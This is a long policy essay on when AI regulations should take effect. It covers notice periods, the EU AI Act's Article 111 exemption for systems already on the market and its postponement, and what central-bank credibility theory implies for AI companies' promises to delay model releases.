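Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed an order telling agencies to build a system through which companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. OpenAI had a model ready before that system existed. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI instead sent the government the names of customers, and officials gave feedback on them. The company went along with this but said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

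OpenAI could improvise because it was dealing directly with the White House over a single model. If the law required dozens of companies to pass an outside evaluation, they couldn't improvise a way to comply when nobody had written the test or approved anyone to run it. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because its standards weren't ready.

A regulator can estimate the minimum lead time by adding up the steps that have to happen one after another. Suppose it needs six months to write a testing standard and another three to approve outside evaluators. The Future Society's estimate for internal evaluations was four months. If developers can't usefully start the internal evaluations until the outside evaluators are in place, the total is 13 months, so a law that gives a year's notice is a month short even for developers who start as early as possible. Adding six months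 to the lead time would fix this, but so would finishing the standard before announcing the date, which is better when the rule also restricts something that companies can stockpile.

### Separate dates within one law

The right length of notice depends on what a company could do with the time. Notice should be as short as possible if the company could use it to defeat the rule, by stockpiling restricted goods or doing something irreversible. If the company needs time to reorganise, the notice should be long enough for the slowest necessary step. Most AI laws contain duties of both kinds, and these need not take effect on the same date.

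| What the rule covers | What a company could do with notice | Sensible lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of chips, memory or chipmaking equipment | Stockpile them | None, or a few days |
| Publishing a model's weights | Publish early; nobody can recall the copies | None, or a few days |
| Telling the regulator about a new model | Collect the information | A few weeks |
| Outside evaluations, incident reporting and risk management | Hire staff and write procedures, or wait | Months, after the standards and evaluators exist |

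The diffusion rule set a later date for some of its data-centre provisions than for most duties, but it gave chip sales the same 120 days as much of the paperwork. A better version would have limited chip sales from the day of publication and kept the long lead time for data centres' security and reporting duties.

A ban can take effect at once because complying with it takes so little preparation. A company only has to stop, as Anthropic did in an evening. The burden falls on customers who relied on the product and did not intend to stockpile it. General licences help these customers by letting some sales continue, but they also give hoarders another chance to stockpile. A regulator could limit that problem by capping each existing customer's monthly purchases at its monthly average for the year before the first leak. If the average included later months, buyers who had already rushed would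 get the largest allowances.

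## Deciding what happens to systems already on the market, and whether to postpone

Once a regulator has set an application date, it has to decide what happens to products already in use on that date. It can make their developers comply at once, give them extra time or exempt the products. If the date later looks too early, the regulator must also decide whether to postpone it. Postponement can change how many products count as already on the market.

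The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems raise both questions. They cover stand-alone systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and migration, as well as systems that serve as safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. Developers of both kinds of system must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

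### Article 111

Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption has no end date and covers both the company that sells a system and the organisations that use it. If a vendor launches hiring software before the duties begin, neither the vendor nor the employers who buy it take on those duties, though discrimination and data-protection law still apply to them. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, a former negotiator of the Act, who expected that such software "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely".

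Systems intended for public authorities get a deadline instead. Soares gives it as 31 December 2030, but the amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 sets it at 2 August 2030. The December date probably comes from an earlier paragraph of the same article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111*, which covers AI components of the EU's own large IT systems, such as its border and visa databases. The EU postponed the high-risk duties without moving the August 2030 deadline, so the time that public authorities' stand-alone systems have to comply fell from four years to two years and eight months.

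For everyone else, keeping the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's preamble treats this as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the developer had planned the change in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules). An exempt system may never have had such an assessment, so the definition is hard to apply. In November 2025, the European Commission's proposal to amend the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), listed guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation. Fixing a bug in a hiring tool should leave the exemption intact, but replacing the language model inside it might not. Many vendors build on another company's model, which that company may withdraw within a year or two. The vendor could then lose its exemption without having wanted to change anything.

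### One unit is enough

The Commission's proposal also included a clarification that makes the exemption easier to obtain. If a company has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same.

The law in force since 27 July 2026 keeps the clarification almost word for word. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, treats the first unit as decisive. However, legislators put the clarification in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding by themselves, and the amended Article 111 doesn't mention units, types or models. A court would probably follow the recital, but a company that relies on it for a product takes a small legal risk.

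Another law firm's briefing, Cooley's *EU AI Act*, notes that this differs from how the EU treats hardware. Normally each unit has to meet the rules in force when it goes on sale, however long the manufacturer has been selling the model. Under the clarification, a manufacturer could sell one AI-equipped medical device to a hospital in July 2028, then sell thousands of identical ones over the following decade without having to meet the new rules.

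This makes rushing cheaper, because a company needs only a finished design and one genuine sale before the deadline, not a sales campaign, a stocked warehouse or a trained support team. In the launch-timing model, cutting the cost of rushing to a quarter of its original level doubles the period after the deadline from which companies bring launches forward. The finished design is the harder requirement, because a company that rushes out an immature product can't fix its serious flaws later without risking the exemption.

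### Warnings of a race to market

Several people expected Article 111 to cause a rush. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that companies would have a reason to launch systems early, especially the riskiest ones, because those carry the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought some companies would "quickly push risky AI systems onto the market". Cooley expected the "compliance cliff" to encourage most businesses to bring launches forward.

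These are all predictions, made before the amendment became law. Lagodinsky and Vranken were criticising the policy, so they had reason to stress its dangers. Cooley was telling clients what to expect, so it is less likely to have exaggerated for political reasons, but it gave no data either.

The launch-timing model can be used to estimate roughly who would rush. The small vendor of hiring software discussed earlier would pay $600,000 to comply and $100,000 a year after that. A permanent exemption would spare it the yearly cost for as long as it sells the product, so over five years it would save about $1.1 million, compared with the first-year bill of $700,000 used earlier. With the same 80 per cent chance that the rule applies and the same cost of hurrying, the vendor would bring forward any launch planned within 94 days after the cutoff date, up from 75 days when only the first-year bill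 is counted.

For stand-alone systems, whose duties now begin on 2 December 2027, those are products due out by early March 2028. A vendor whose next product is due in summer 2028 has little reason to change its plans, so Cooley's "most businesses" is probably too strong. If vendors act as late as the American truck buyers did, not much of a rush would be visible yet.

Lagodinsky's claim about the riskiest systems is plausible but uncertain. The more duties the rules impose on a system, the more its vendor saves by launching it early. But a fault in a system that screens patients or job applicants can lose its vendor customers and lead to lawsuits, which makes rushing riskier.

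### Reasons to exempt existing systems

Even if exemptions encourage some rushing, there are decent reasons to have them. A vendor that launched a hiring tool in 2022 obeyed the law at the time, and set its prices and signed contracts on that basis. Its customers need to know whether they can keep using the tool. The AI Act's preamble gives legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for users as the reasons for the exemption.

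Redesign can also cost far more than complying from the start, since some of the duties concern how a developer built the system. A developer that can't reconstruct its training records would have to retrain the system or withdraw it, and would probably withdraw an old product with few customers. A hospital that loses a useful tool this way isn't necessarily safer. Official cost estimates haven't helped much in judging how often this would happen. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a research briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission originally put companies' maximum cost at €10,000 and later conceded that several of its estimates might be too low.

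These arguments are most convincing for systems older than the law. A vendor that launches a system in November 2027 will have had more than three years to read the requirements and could have kept proper records from the first day of development. Yet Article 111 gives it the same exemption as the vendor from 2022.

A permanent exemption also creates problems that grow over time. A company that launches in January 2028 pays costs that its established rivals avoid, and those rivals have a reason to keep selling old products. If a vendor finds that its exempt tool unfairly rejects older applicants, the proper fix may be a major redesign. That would bring the tool under the full duties, so the vendor might choose a small patch instead.

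### How postponement enlarged the exemption

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for embedded ones. The amendment postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The case for delay was mostly practical. The Commission pointed to delays in designating the bodies that would assess systems, as well as the late standards and national authorities. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry's trade association, argued for settling the timeline first, so that legislators could debate the rest of the Act without "artificial time pressure". According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying the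 amendments were technical.

Consumer and civil-society groups objected. Campaigners also complained about unequal access to the Commission. Soares cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in which business groups accounted for 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 and NGOs for 16 per cent. That imbalance may explain why the Commission preferred delay to other remedies, but the standards were in fact missing. Small firms that answered the Commission's call for evidence mostly asked for guidance, tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

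The postponement also moved the cut-off for exempting existing systems, a less obvious effect that may matter more than any rush. The original Article 111, as reproduced by SpringLex, a website that publishes EU legislation, exempted high-risk systems launched before 2 August 2026. In the amendment, legislators replaced that date with a reference to the start of the duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a German law firm's guide, confirms that the cut-off therefore moved to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

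So every stand-alone system launched in those extra 16 months becomes exempt, including those whose vendors never considered rushing. If vendors like the one in the example together launch one system a week, rushing would exempt about 13 systems and the later cut-off about 70.

Legislators could have postponed the duties and left the cut-off unchanged. A vendor that launched a system in October 2026 would then have had 14 months to bring it into compliance. That would have dealt with the missing standards without permanently exempting more than a year's worth of new products.

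### A fixed date or a movable one

The Commission had originally proposed a movable start date. The duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after it decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available, and those for embedded systems after 12 months. The plan also set the latest dates on which the duties could begin, and those dates became law. If the Commission had decided on the day the amendment took effect, the first duties would have applied in late January 2027, ten months earlier than they now will.

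Business groups disagreed about whether the dates should depend on when standards were ready. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates tied to the availability of standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates. Company size may explain some of the disagreement. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret the law without a standard and mainly wants to know the deadline, while a small one may not know what to build until the standard arrives.

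Governments tended to favour fixed dates. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects member states' views, Denmark backed definitive deadlines and Ireland called a fixed, predictable extension essential for legal certainty. The Council adopted fixed dates as its position in March 2026, and Parliament's two lead committees did the same five days later. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the fixed delays as one of the main compromises kept in the final law.

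Fixed dates were probably the better choice. Cooley pointed out that the proposal had no clear test for when support was "adequate", and advised clients to plan for both an early and a late start. The condition was also incomplete because it depended on standards and guidelines but not on whether national authorities were in place, even though their absence was one reason for the delay.

Companies' experts help write European technical standards, so a movable date would also have given companies that wanted more time a reason to work slowly, though the latest possible dates limited how much they could gain. A movable date wouldn't have prevented rushing either, because six months' notice is about twice the 94 days within which the hiring-software vendor would bring a launch forward.

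A fixed date has the weakness that duties take effect even if the standards aren't ready. Denmark asked for guidance at least six months before the duties apply. The final law requires the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how developers should monitor systems after sale, only three months before the first duties begin. If the main standards are late again, the EU will face the same decision in 2027 as in 2026. It could make that decision easier by publishing a due date for each standard now and announcing what companies may rely on if one is missing. Central banks have struggled with a similar choice between tying interest rates to dates and tying them to conditions.

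### What delay teaches companies

A postponement is hardest on the companies that prepared for the original date. Suppose two vendors each plan to launch a hiring tool in September 2026. One spends $600,000 to comply by August and starts paying the $100,000 yearly cost, while the other does nothing. If a 16-month postponement only delays the duties, the first vendor has spent the $600,000 too early, which costs it about $72,000 if it could have earned 10 per cent a year on the money. It also pays about $133,000 in running costs before it needs to. Complying on time therefore leaves it roughly $205,000 worse off than the vendor that waited.

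The EU's postponement was worse than this for the vendor that complied early, because both tools are now exempt as long as their designs stay much the same. Legally, the first vendor needn't have spent anything on this product. It may recover some of the money if customers prefer a compliant tool, or if it can reuse the work for its next one.

Other companies can learn from this to wait. Imagine a company that thinks legislators are either firm, with a 90 per cent chance of keeping any given date, or soft, with a 40 per cent chance. It starts out 70 per cent confident that they are firm, so it puts the chance that the next date holds at 75 per cent. In the earlier example, preparing early made sense above about 71 per cent, so the company prepares. Then legislators postpone. By Bayes' rule, the company's confidence that they are firm falls to 28 per cent and the chance it gives the next date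 falls to 54 per cent, so next time it waits. Legislators would have to keep two dates in a row to bring the figure back above 71 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and different ones would give a slower or faster recovery.)

Unlike the company in this example, a sensible company would consider why legislators postponed. If the EU delays rules when its own standards are late, a company can track progress on the standards and prepare when they are on schedule. The EU also kept its dates for general-purpose models, and the same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps with little more than four months' notice. Keeping the August 2026 date could also have damaged credibility, because companies would have seen duties begin in countries with no authority to enforce them.

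It is unclear how many companies waited. The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence in autumn 2025, and another 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. But the respondents chose to take part, and they mainly discussed burdens and the changes they wanted. Researchers could learn more by asking a random sample of vendors what they had spent on compliance by the time the Commission proposed the delay, then asking again before December 2027. If vendors that had prepared the first time were holding back the second time, that would be decent evidence that companies learn to wait when deadlines are postponed.

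The way the EU postponed also made planning harder. For eight months after the Commission's proposal, the old date was still the law while many companies expected a new one. Cooley warned that if negotiations failed, the original duties would apply in August, possibly before the standards existed. Finland wanted companies to have notice well before August and opposed adding new bans that might slow the talks. The Commission had bundled the new dates with changes to staff training, data protection and enforcement, and the final law appeared only nine days before the original deadline. A short law that changed only the dates might have passed months earlier.

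Colorado has postponed its law on high-risk AI more than once. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 and urged legislators to improve it before the duties began in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes, so in August 2025 they moved the date to 30 June 2026. This was a worse signal than the EU's delay, because a company can check whether a standard has been published but can't easily tell when legislators will settle what a law should require.

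### Ways to write an exemption

The simplest alternative to a permanent exemption is no exemption. The EU does this for practices it prohibits altogether, so the nudification ban applied on 2 December 2026 to apps already on sale as well as to new ones, and developers couldn't escape it by launching early. This is reasonable when a product is harmful enough that users should lose it, but harsh on the developer of a hospital system who needs a year to rewrite the documentation.

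A regulator can instead exempt only the systems already on the market on the day it announces the rule. Anything launched later has to comply once the duties begin, so vendors gain nothing by rushing to launch after the announcement. If the EU had set its cut-off at 1 August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, vendors of every system launched since then would have to comply in December 2027. The exemption would still cover older products, for which the fairness argument is strongest.

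Choosing the cut-off date is difficult. If it were the day of the Commission's first proposal, developers would have had to design products to meet requirements that negotiators later rewrote. A cut-off on the day the final text is published avoids this, but it lets companies that follow the negotiations rush products to market beforehand, as some landowners rushed to fell trees before the woodpecker map was published. The early rush would probably be smaller for AI, because finishing an AI product takes longer than felling trees.

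With a catch-up deadline, older systems get extra time but eventually have to comply. The EU gave older general-purpose models two years. It gave providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video four months to start marking their output as AI-generated. The Commission and the Council had wanted six months, Parliament three, and CCIA Europe a year.

A two-year catch-up period would reduce rushing. The hiring-software vendor would avoid two years of running costs, worth $200,000, and gain about $104,000 by paying the initial $600,000 later. Its total saving from launching early would be about $304,000, down from $1.1 million under a permanent exemption. By the launch-timing formula, vendors would rush launches planned within 49 days of the date, compared with 94 days under a permanent exemption.

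Another option is to end the exemption when the product is next updated. The EU's exemption is a lenient version of this, since only a significant design change ends it. A strict version would end it with any new release except a security or bug fix. If the vendor updates its tool every six months, launching just before the deadline saves it about $78,000, and the period shrinks to 25 days.

A vendor could hold back its updates to stay exempt longer. In this example, each month of delay saves it around $13,000, so it would release any update that brought in more than that. A small vendor with a stable product might well wait, leaving its customers with an ageing tool. This is why the security exception matters, and it should also cover changes that make a system less discriminatory or less dangerous.

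| Treatment of existing systems | EU example | What the vendor saves by launching early | Launches that move forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption unless the design changes significantly | High-risk systems | $1.1 million over five years | Those within 94 days of the date |
| No exemption | Prohibited practices | Nothing | None |
| Cut-off on the day of announcement | None | Nothing, once the rule is public | None after the announcement |
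| Two-year catch-up deadline | General-purpose models | About $304,000 | Those within 49 days |
| Exemption ends with the next update, six months later | None in this strict form | About $78,000 | Those within 25 days |

Most AI rules could sensibly combine a cut-off on the day the final text appears with a later deadline for systems already on the market by then to comply. That deadline could be as long as perhaps two or three years, because companies could no longer qualify new products for it by rushing them to market. The law should state the cut-off as a calendar date, as the original Article 111 did, and legislators who later postpone the duties should not move that date.

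## Why announced commitments lose belief, and what central banks did about it

The EU said it postponed the high-risk duties because standards were missing. Suppose the standards had been ready but most vendors had done nothing to prepare. Enforcing the duties on time would have meant taking useful software away from hospitals and employers, and legislators might well have postponed them anyway. A vendor who expected this would have had a good reason not to prepare. Time inconsistency can undermine a rule in this way even if everyone who announced it was sincere.

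Economists have studied this problem mainly in central banks, which promise low inflation and later have reasons to allow more. Some of their remedies carry over to AI, though with drawbacks, while others rely on conditions that AI doesn't meet.

### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody live. The government says it won't build levees there, and people who believed this would build elsewhere. But people know that the government will protect the plain once it is full of houses, so they build there anyway, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

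Suppose a levee costs $30 million, a flood would do $500,000 of damage to each house, and each family gains $100,000 from living by the river. The government wouldn't build a levee for one house, but it would for 100, because $30 million is less than the $50 million of damage. The families end up $10 million better off and taxpayers $30 million worse off. An announcement that no levee will be built therefore fails once more than 60 families expect each other to build houses there.

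AI deadlines have the same weakness. A regulator can fine one vendor that ignored a deadline, but if most vendors ignored it, punishing them all may do more harm than waiting. Each vendor's best choice therefore depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

The government in this example looks ahead and is well informed, and each of its decisions is the best one available at the time. But Kydland and Prescott explain that people choose where to live by predicting those decisions. Once people have chosen, the government has no reason to consider how its policy affected their choices.

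Their other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Governments therefore fix the length of a patent in advance. An AI regulator could face a similar temptation if it promised leniency to companies that report their own incidents. Once a company had reported, the regulator might want to punish it, but if it did, the next company would keep quiet.

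### Inflation that buys nothing

Kydland and Prescott then apply the argument to inflation, in work that helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. Unexpected inflation can be useful to a government. Employers and workers often agree wages in advance, so if prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983) calculated in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that, with American public debt at around $1 trillion in 1981, each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

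These benefits come only from surprise. People who expect inflation ask for higher wages and higher interest rates, which cancels the gain. Barro and Gordon describe the central bank's loss in each period as

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts. The number a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much the bank gains from each point of surprise inflation.

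By the time the bank acts, πᵉ is fixed. A little more inflation adds aπ to the loss for each extra point and takes b away, so the bank keeps going until the two are equal:

π = b/a

If a = 1 and b = 4, the bank chooses 4 per cent inflation. The public can do the same calculation and expects 4 per cent, so there is no surprise and no gain, and the bank is left with a loss of 8 from the inflation. If inflation were zero and everybody expected it, employment would be the same and the loss would be zero.

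The bank can't avoid this outcome just by announcing zero inflation. If people believed the announcement, the bank could raise inflation to 4 per cent, lose the same 8 from inflation and gain 16 from the surprise. It would end up 8 better off than if it kept its word. People know this, so they don't believe the announcement.

### How strict a promise can be

A bank that will face the same public again has something to lose. In Barro and Gordon's model, a bank that breaks its promise loses people's trust for one period. They expect the full b/a during that period and then trust the bank again. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a loss of 1 in the next period is worth to the bank today. If the bank promised an inflation rate of π*, it gains this much by breaking the promise:

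(a/2)(b/a − π*)²

The period of lost trust costs it

δ(a/2)[(b/a)² − π*²]

The promise is believable if the cost is at least as large as the gain. Setting them equal and dividing both by (a/2)(b/a − π*) leaves

b/a − π* = δ(b/a + π*)

and therefore

π* = (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With a = 1, b = 4 and δ = 0.9, the lowest believable inflation rate is about 0.21 per cent. A promise of zero inflation fails because the bank would gain 8 by breaking it and lose only 7.2. At 0.21 per cent, the gain and the loss are both about 7.18, so the bank has no reason to break its promise.

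A bank that promises zero inflation will therefore end up with 4 per cent, while a bank that promises 0.21 per cent will achieve it. People may disbelieve the strictest promise but believe a slightly milder one. This is probably the theory's most useful result for anyone drafting an AI commitment, because critics and supporters both tend to judge a promise by how strict it sounds.

How much milder the promise has to be depends on how much the bank cares about the future:

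| Discount factor (δ) | Lowest believable inflation when b/a is 4 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 per cent |
| 0.7 | 0.71 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1.33 per cent |
| 0.2 | 2.67 per cent |
| 0 | 4 per cent |

Barro and Gordon point out that a chance of the game ending lowers δ, just as impatience does. If there is an even chance each period that the game will end, a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.45 and the lowest believable rate rises to about 1.5 per cent. A known final period is worse still. Nobody can punish a promise broken in the last period, so everyone expects the bank to break it. The bank then has no trust left to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

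Wars and other emergencies also weaken promises. A government at war needs money immediately, which raises b and lowers δ. Barro and Gordon think a central bank should prepare for this by accepting some economic pain in quiet years, even a recession, because the trust it earns is worth most in an emergency.

The figure of 0.21 per cent is uncertain because it depends on how long people stay distrustful, which Barro and Gordon admit they have no satisfactory way of working out. If distrust lasted two periods instead of one, a central bank that broke a promise of zero inflation would lose 13.7 and gain 8, so the promise would be believable. Longer distrust isn't always better. When inflation depends partly on luck, people will sometimes lose trust in a bank that did nothing wrong, and this mistake does more harm the longer the distrust lasts.

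A promise also becomes less reliable the longer it has to last. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best plan it can and has the same chance of abandoning it in every period. If that chance is 5 per cent a quarter, a promise lasts five years on average but has a 66 per cent chance of lasting two years.

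### Giving the decision to someone else

A government can let someone else decide instead of relying on its own reputation. Rogoff (1985) argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a banker whose weight on inflation, a, is 4 instead of 1 would choose inflation of 1 per cent. Society's loss would fall from 8 to 0.5 without anyone having to promise low inflation.

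The drawback is that a banker this worried about inflation does too little to protect jobs after an unexpected shock, such as a jump in oil prices, so employment swings more than it should. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore gives inflation a large but finite weight.

Delegation also solves only part of the problem, because whoever appointed the banker may be able to overrule or dismiss them. It works to the extent that overruling or dismissing the banker is slow, public and embarrassing. An AI company could give a safety board the power to block a launch, but few people would rely on the board if the chief executive could replace its members at will. A board that lost nothing from delays might also hold back harmless models, much as Rogoff's banker neglects jobs.

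### Penalties in a contract

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed changing the banker's pay instead of choosing an unusual banker. Suppose the banker loses t for every point of inflation. The extra cost of a further point is now aπ + t, and the banker stops where this equals b:

π = (b − t)/a

If t = b, the banker chooses zero inflation. In the example, the penalty is then worth 4 for each point of inflation. The penalty lowers the inflation the banker chooses by the same amount in every situation, so it doesn't change how the banker responds to shocks. Walsh's contract therefore avoids the swings in employment that come with Rogoff's banker.

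A lower target can have the same effect as the penalty, according to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The banker in the example overshoots by four points, so a government that wants zero inflation could set a target of minus 4 per cent. In practice, a bank that missed its published target by four points every year would appear to be failing, which would hurt its credibility.

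New Zealand came closest to trying a contract. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the central bank governor sign an agreement that defines price stability (Christainsen, *The Role of Forecasting in Meeting Inflation Targets*). Walsh argues in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (1995) that the law amounts to a dismissal rule. The best such rule would remove the governor if inflation, adjusted for supply shocks and errors in measuring prices, passed a critical level. The law comes close to this, but the government can renegotiate the target and has an incentive to set it too high. Walsh added in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability as the Sole Objective of Monetary Policy* (1995) that the system had not yet faced a real test.

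A penalty works only if the person who collects it still wants to when the time comes. A government that benefits from surprise inflation may not want to punish the central bank governor who caused it. An AI company that promised to pay a fine to itself, or to a foundation it controls, would have the same problem. A promise to pay an outside trustee would be more believable if the contract defined a breach clearly enough for a court to recognise one.

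### Escape clauses

A promise that allows no exceptions can be disastrous in a crisis nobody foresaw. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, favour a simple rule that outsiders can verify, combined with discretion for rare shocks. Their argument applies when waiting to work out a better rule would be harmful and time inconsistency is a serious problem. A government can also combine this approach with delegation. It appoints a strict central banker but keeps the politically damaging option of removing them, so the banker gives way when a shock is extreme.

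The penalty for using the clause must be neither too low nor too high. Suppose that in one year out of twenty an emergency raises b from 4 to 10. The bank then gains 50 by breaking a promise of zero inflation, compared with 8 in an ordinary year. If the penalty, in embarrassment and lost support, is 20, the bank uses the clause only in emergencies. If it is 5, the bank uses the clause every year and the promise means nothing.

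Even a well-designed clause does some harm in ordinary years. Inflation is 10 per cent in one year out of twenty and zero in the others, so people expect 0.5 per cent. In an ordinary year, inflation is lower than people expected, which adds 2 to the bank's loss. Averaged over all years, the clause's benefit in emergencies only just outweighs this harm, before counting the loss from invoking the clause.

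The effect of an escape clause in an AI commitment depends on who decides that an emergency exists and what consequences they face for that decision. A company that can drop a safeguard just by declaring that a competitor lacks it faces almost no deterrent, and would probably use the clause less if it first had to notify a regulator and publish its evidence.

### Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

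Many countries have followed the advice to delegate. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. The paper's well-known chart, which appears in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, uses average inflation from 1955 to 1988.

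Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected the average level or variability of growth or unemployment. The result for average unemployment fits the theory, since inflation that people expect creates no jobs. The result for its variability fits Rogoff's argument less well, because a strict central banker should make employment less stable. Either that effect is small in practice, or independent central banks weren't achieving low inflation in the way Rogoff described.

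A correlation across sixteen countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. The economist Adam Posen suggested that both had a common cause. Where banks and other financial firms dislike inflation and have political influence, they get low inflation and an independent central bank. Otherwise, politicians can ignore or undo a law that makes the bank independent. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, report that Posen's measure of financial firms' opposition to inflation predicts average inflation, and that independence doesn't improve the prediction once Posen controls for this opposition.

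In their own study of 62 countries between 1973 and 1994, Campillo and Miron also found that a central bank's legal independence made almost no difference to average inflation, after allowing for openness to trade, political stability, past inflation and the government's need for revenue. Financial firms' opposition to inflation played only a small role too, so the results don't simply confirm Posen's explanation. Earlier studies they review had found that more independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but with higher inflation in middle- and low-income countries.

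Others have criticised the data. Cargill's *The Statistical Relationship Between Inflation and Independence of the Central Bank* (1996) argues that the records of the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve contradict the supposed link. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* questions how researchers turned legal texts into scores, and objects that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates.

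The evidence suggests that independence is more a sign of political commitment than a substitute for it. A law that declares an AI regulator independent may therefore change little unless some powerful group wants the rules enforced. Companies that have already paid to comply could be such a group, because they lose out when the regulator excuses their competitors. Some truck buyers relied on similar reasoning about the 2027 engine standards.

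### A toy case of holding back a model

The same comparison of gain and punishment gives a rough limit on how long a company can credibly promise to delay a model. Suppose holding the model back costs $300 million a week, and breaking the promise would cost the company $2 billion in lost trust among customers, staff and governments. These numbers are invented. The longest pause the company would keep to unaided is

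$2 billion ÷ $300 million per week ≈ 6.7 weeks

If the company promises to wait six weeks, it loses $1.8 billion by keeping the promise and $2 billion by breaking it, so it keeps it. Keeping a promise to wait twelve weeks would cost $3.6 billion, so the company would do better to break it. It would lose the same $2 billion whenever it broke the promise, so it may as well launch at once. Asking for twelve weeks instead of six could therefore result in no pause.

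The company is most tempted to abandon the pause at the beginning. If it gets through the first five and a half weeks of a twelve-week pause, the rest costs less than $2 billion, so it has reason to finish. A government that can compel only a short delay might therefore get a much longer one by combining its order with the company's promise.

| Situation | Cost of each week | Cost of breaking the promise | Longest believable pause |
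|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | $300 million | $2 billion | 6.7 weeks |
| The company also forfeits $1 billion to a trustee | $300 million | $3 billion | 10 weeks |
| A rival launches a strong model | $500 million | $2 billion | 4 weeks |
| The main rival pauses too | $100 million | $2 billion | 20 weeks |
| Even odds that reputation soon stops mattering | $300 million | $1 billion | 3.3 weeks |

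Whether a promise to delay is believable depends at least as much on the weekly cost of delay as on the company's character. The toy case's $300 million a week is about a quarter of Anthropic's weekly revenue in July 2026, so it describes a model that would transform the business. For a more modest model, at the $1.8 million a day estimated earlier, a pause could last three years before its cost exceeded the value of a $2 billion reputation. Promises to delay are therefore least believable for the most valuable models, which may also be the ones people most want delayed.

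### Where the comparison with central banks breaks down

The $2 billion depends on people being able to tell when a company has broken its promise. Central banks' promises are easier to check, because most rich countries publish inflation figures every month and nearly everyone accepts them. AI safety has no equivalent. Developers can't agree on how to measure capability, let alone safety, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

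Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether a company was careful, because they depend partly on luck. A careless developer may go years without a serious incident. In Barro and Gordon's terms, the public would often punish a careful company that had bad luck. It makes more sense to promise actions that outsiders can check, such as letting a named evaluator test a model for four weeks before launch, than to promise that the model will be safe.

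A central bank also benefits from being believed. In the example, discretion leaves the bank itself worse off by 8 per period, so it has a strong reason to look for a way to bind itself. An AI company that launches early keeps the revenue, and may prefer a vague promise that brings good publicity without restricting it much. It also has competitors, whereas a central bank doesn't lose customers to a neighbour that breaks an inflation promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, others have a market incentive to follow.

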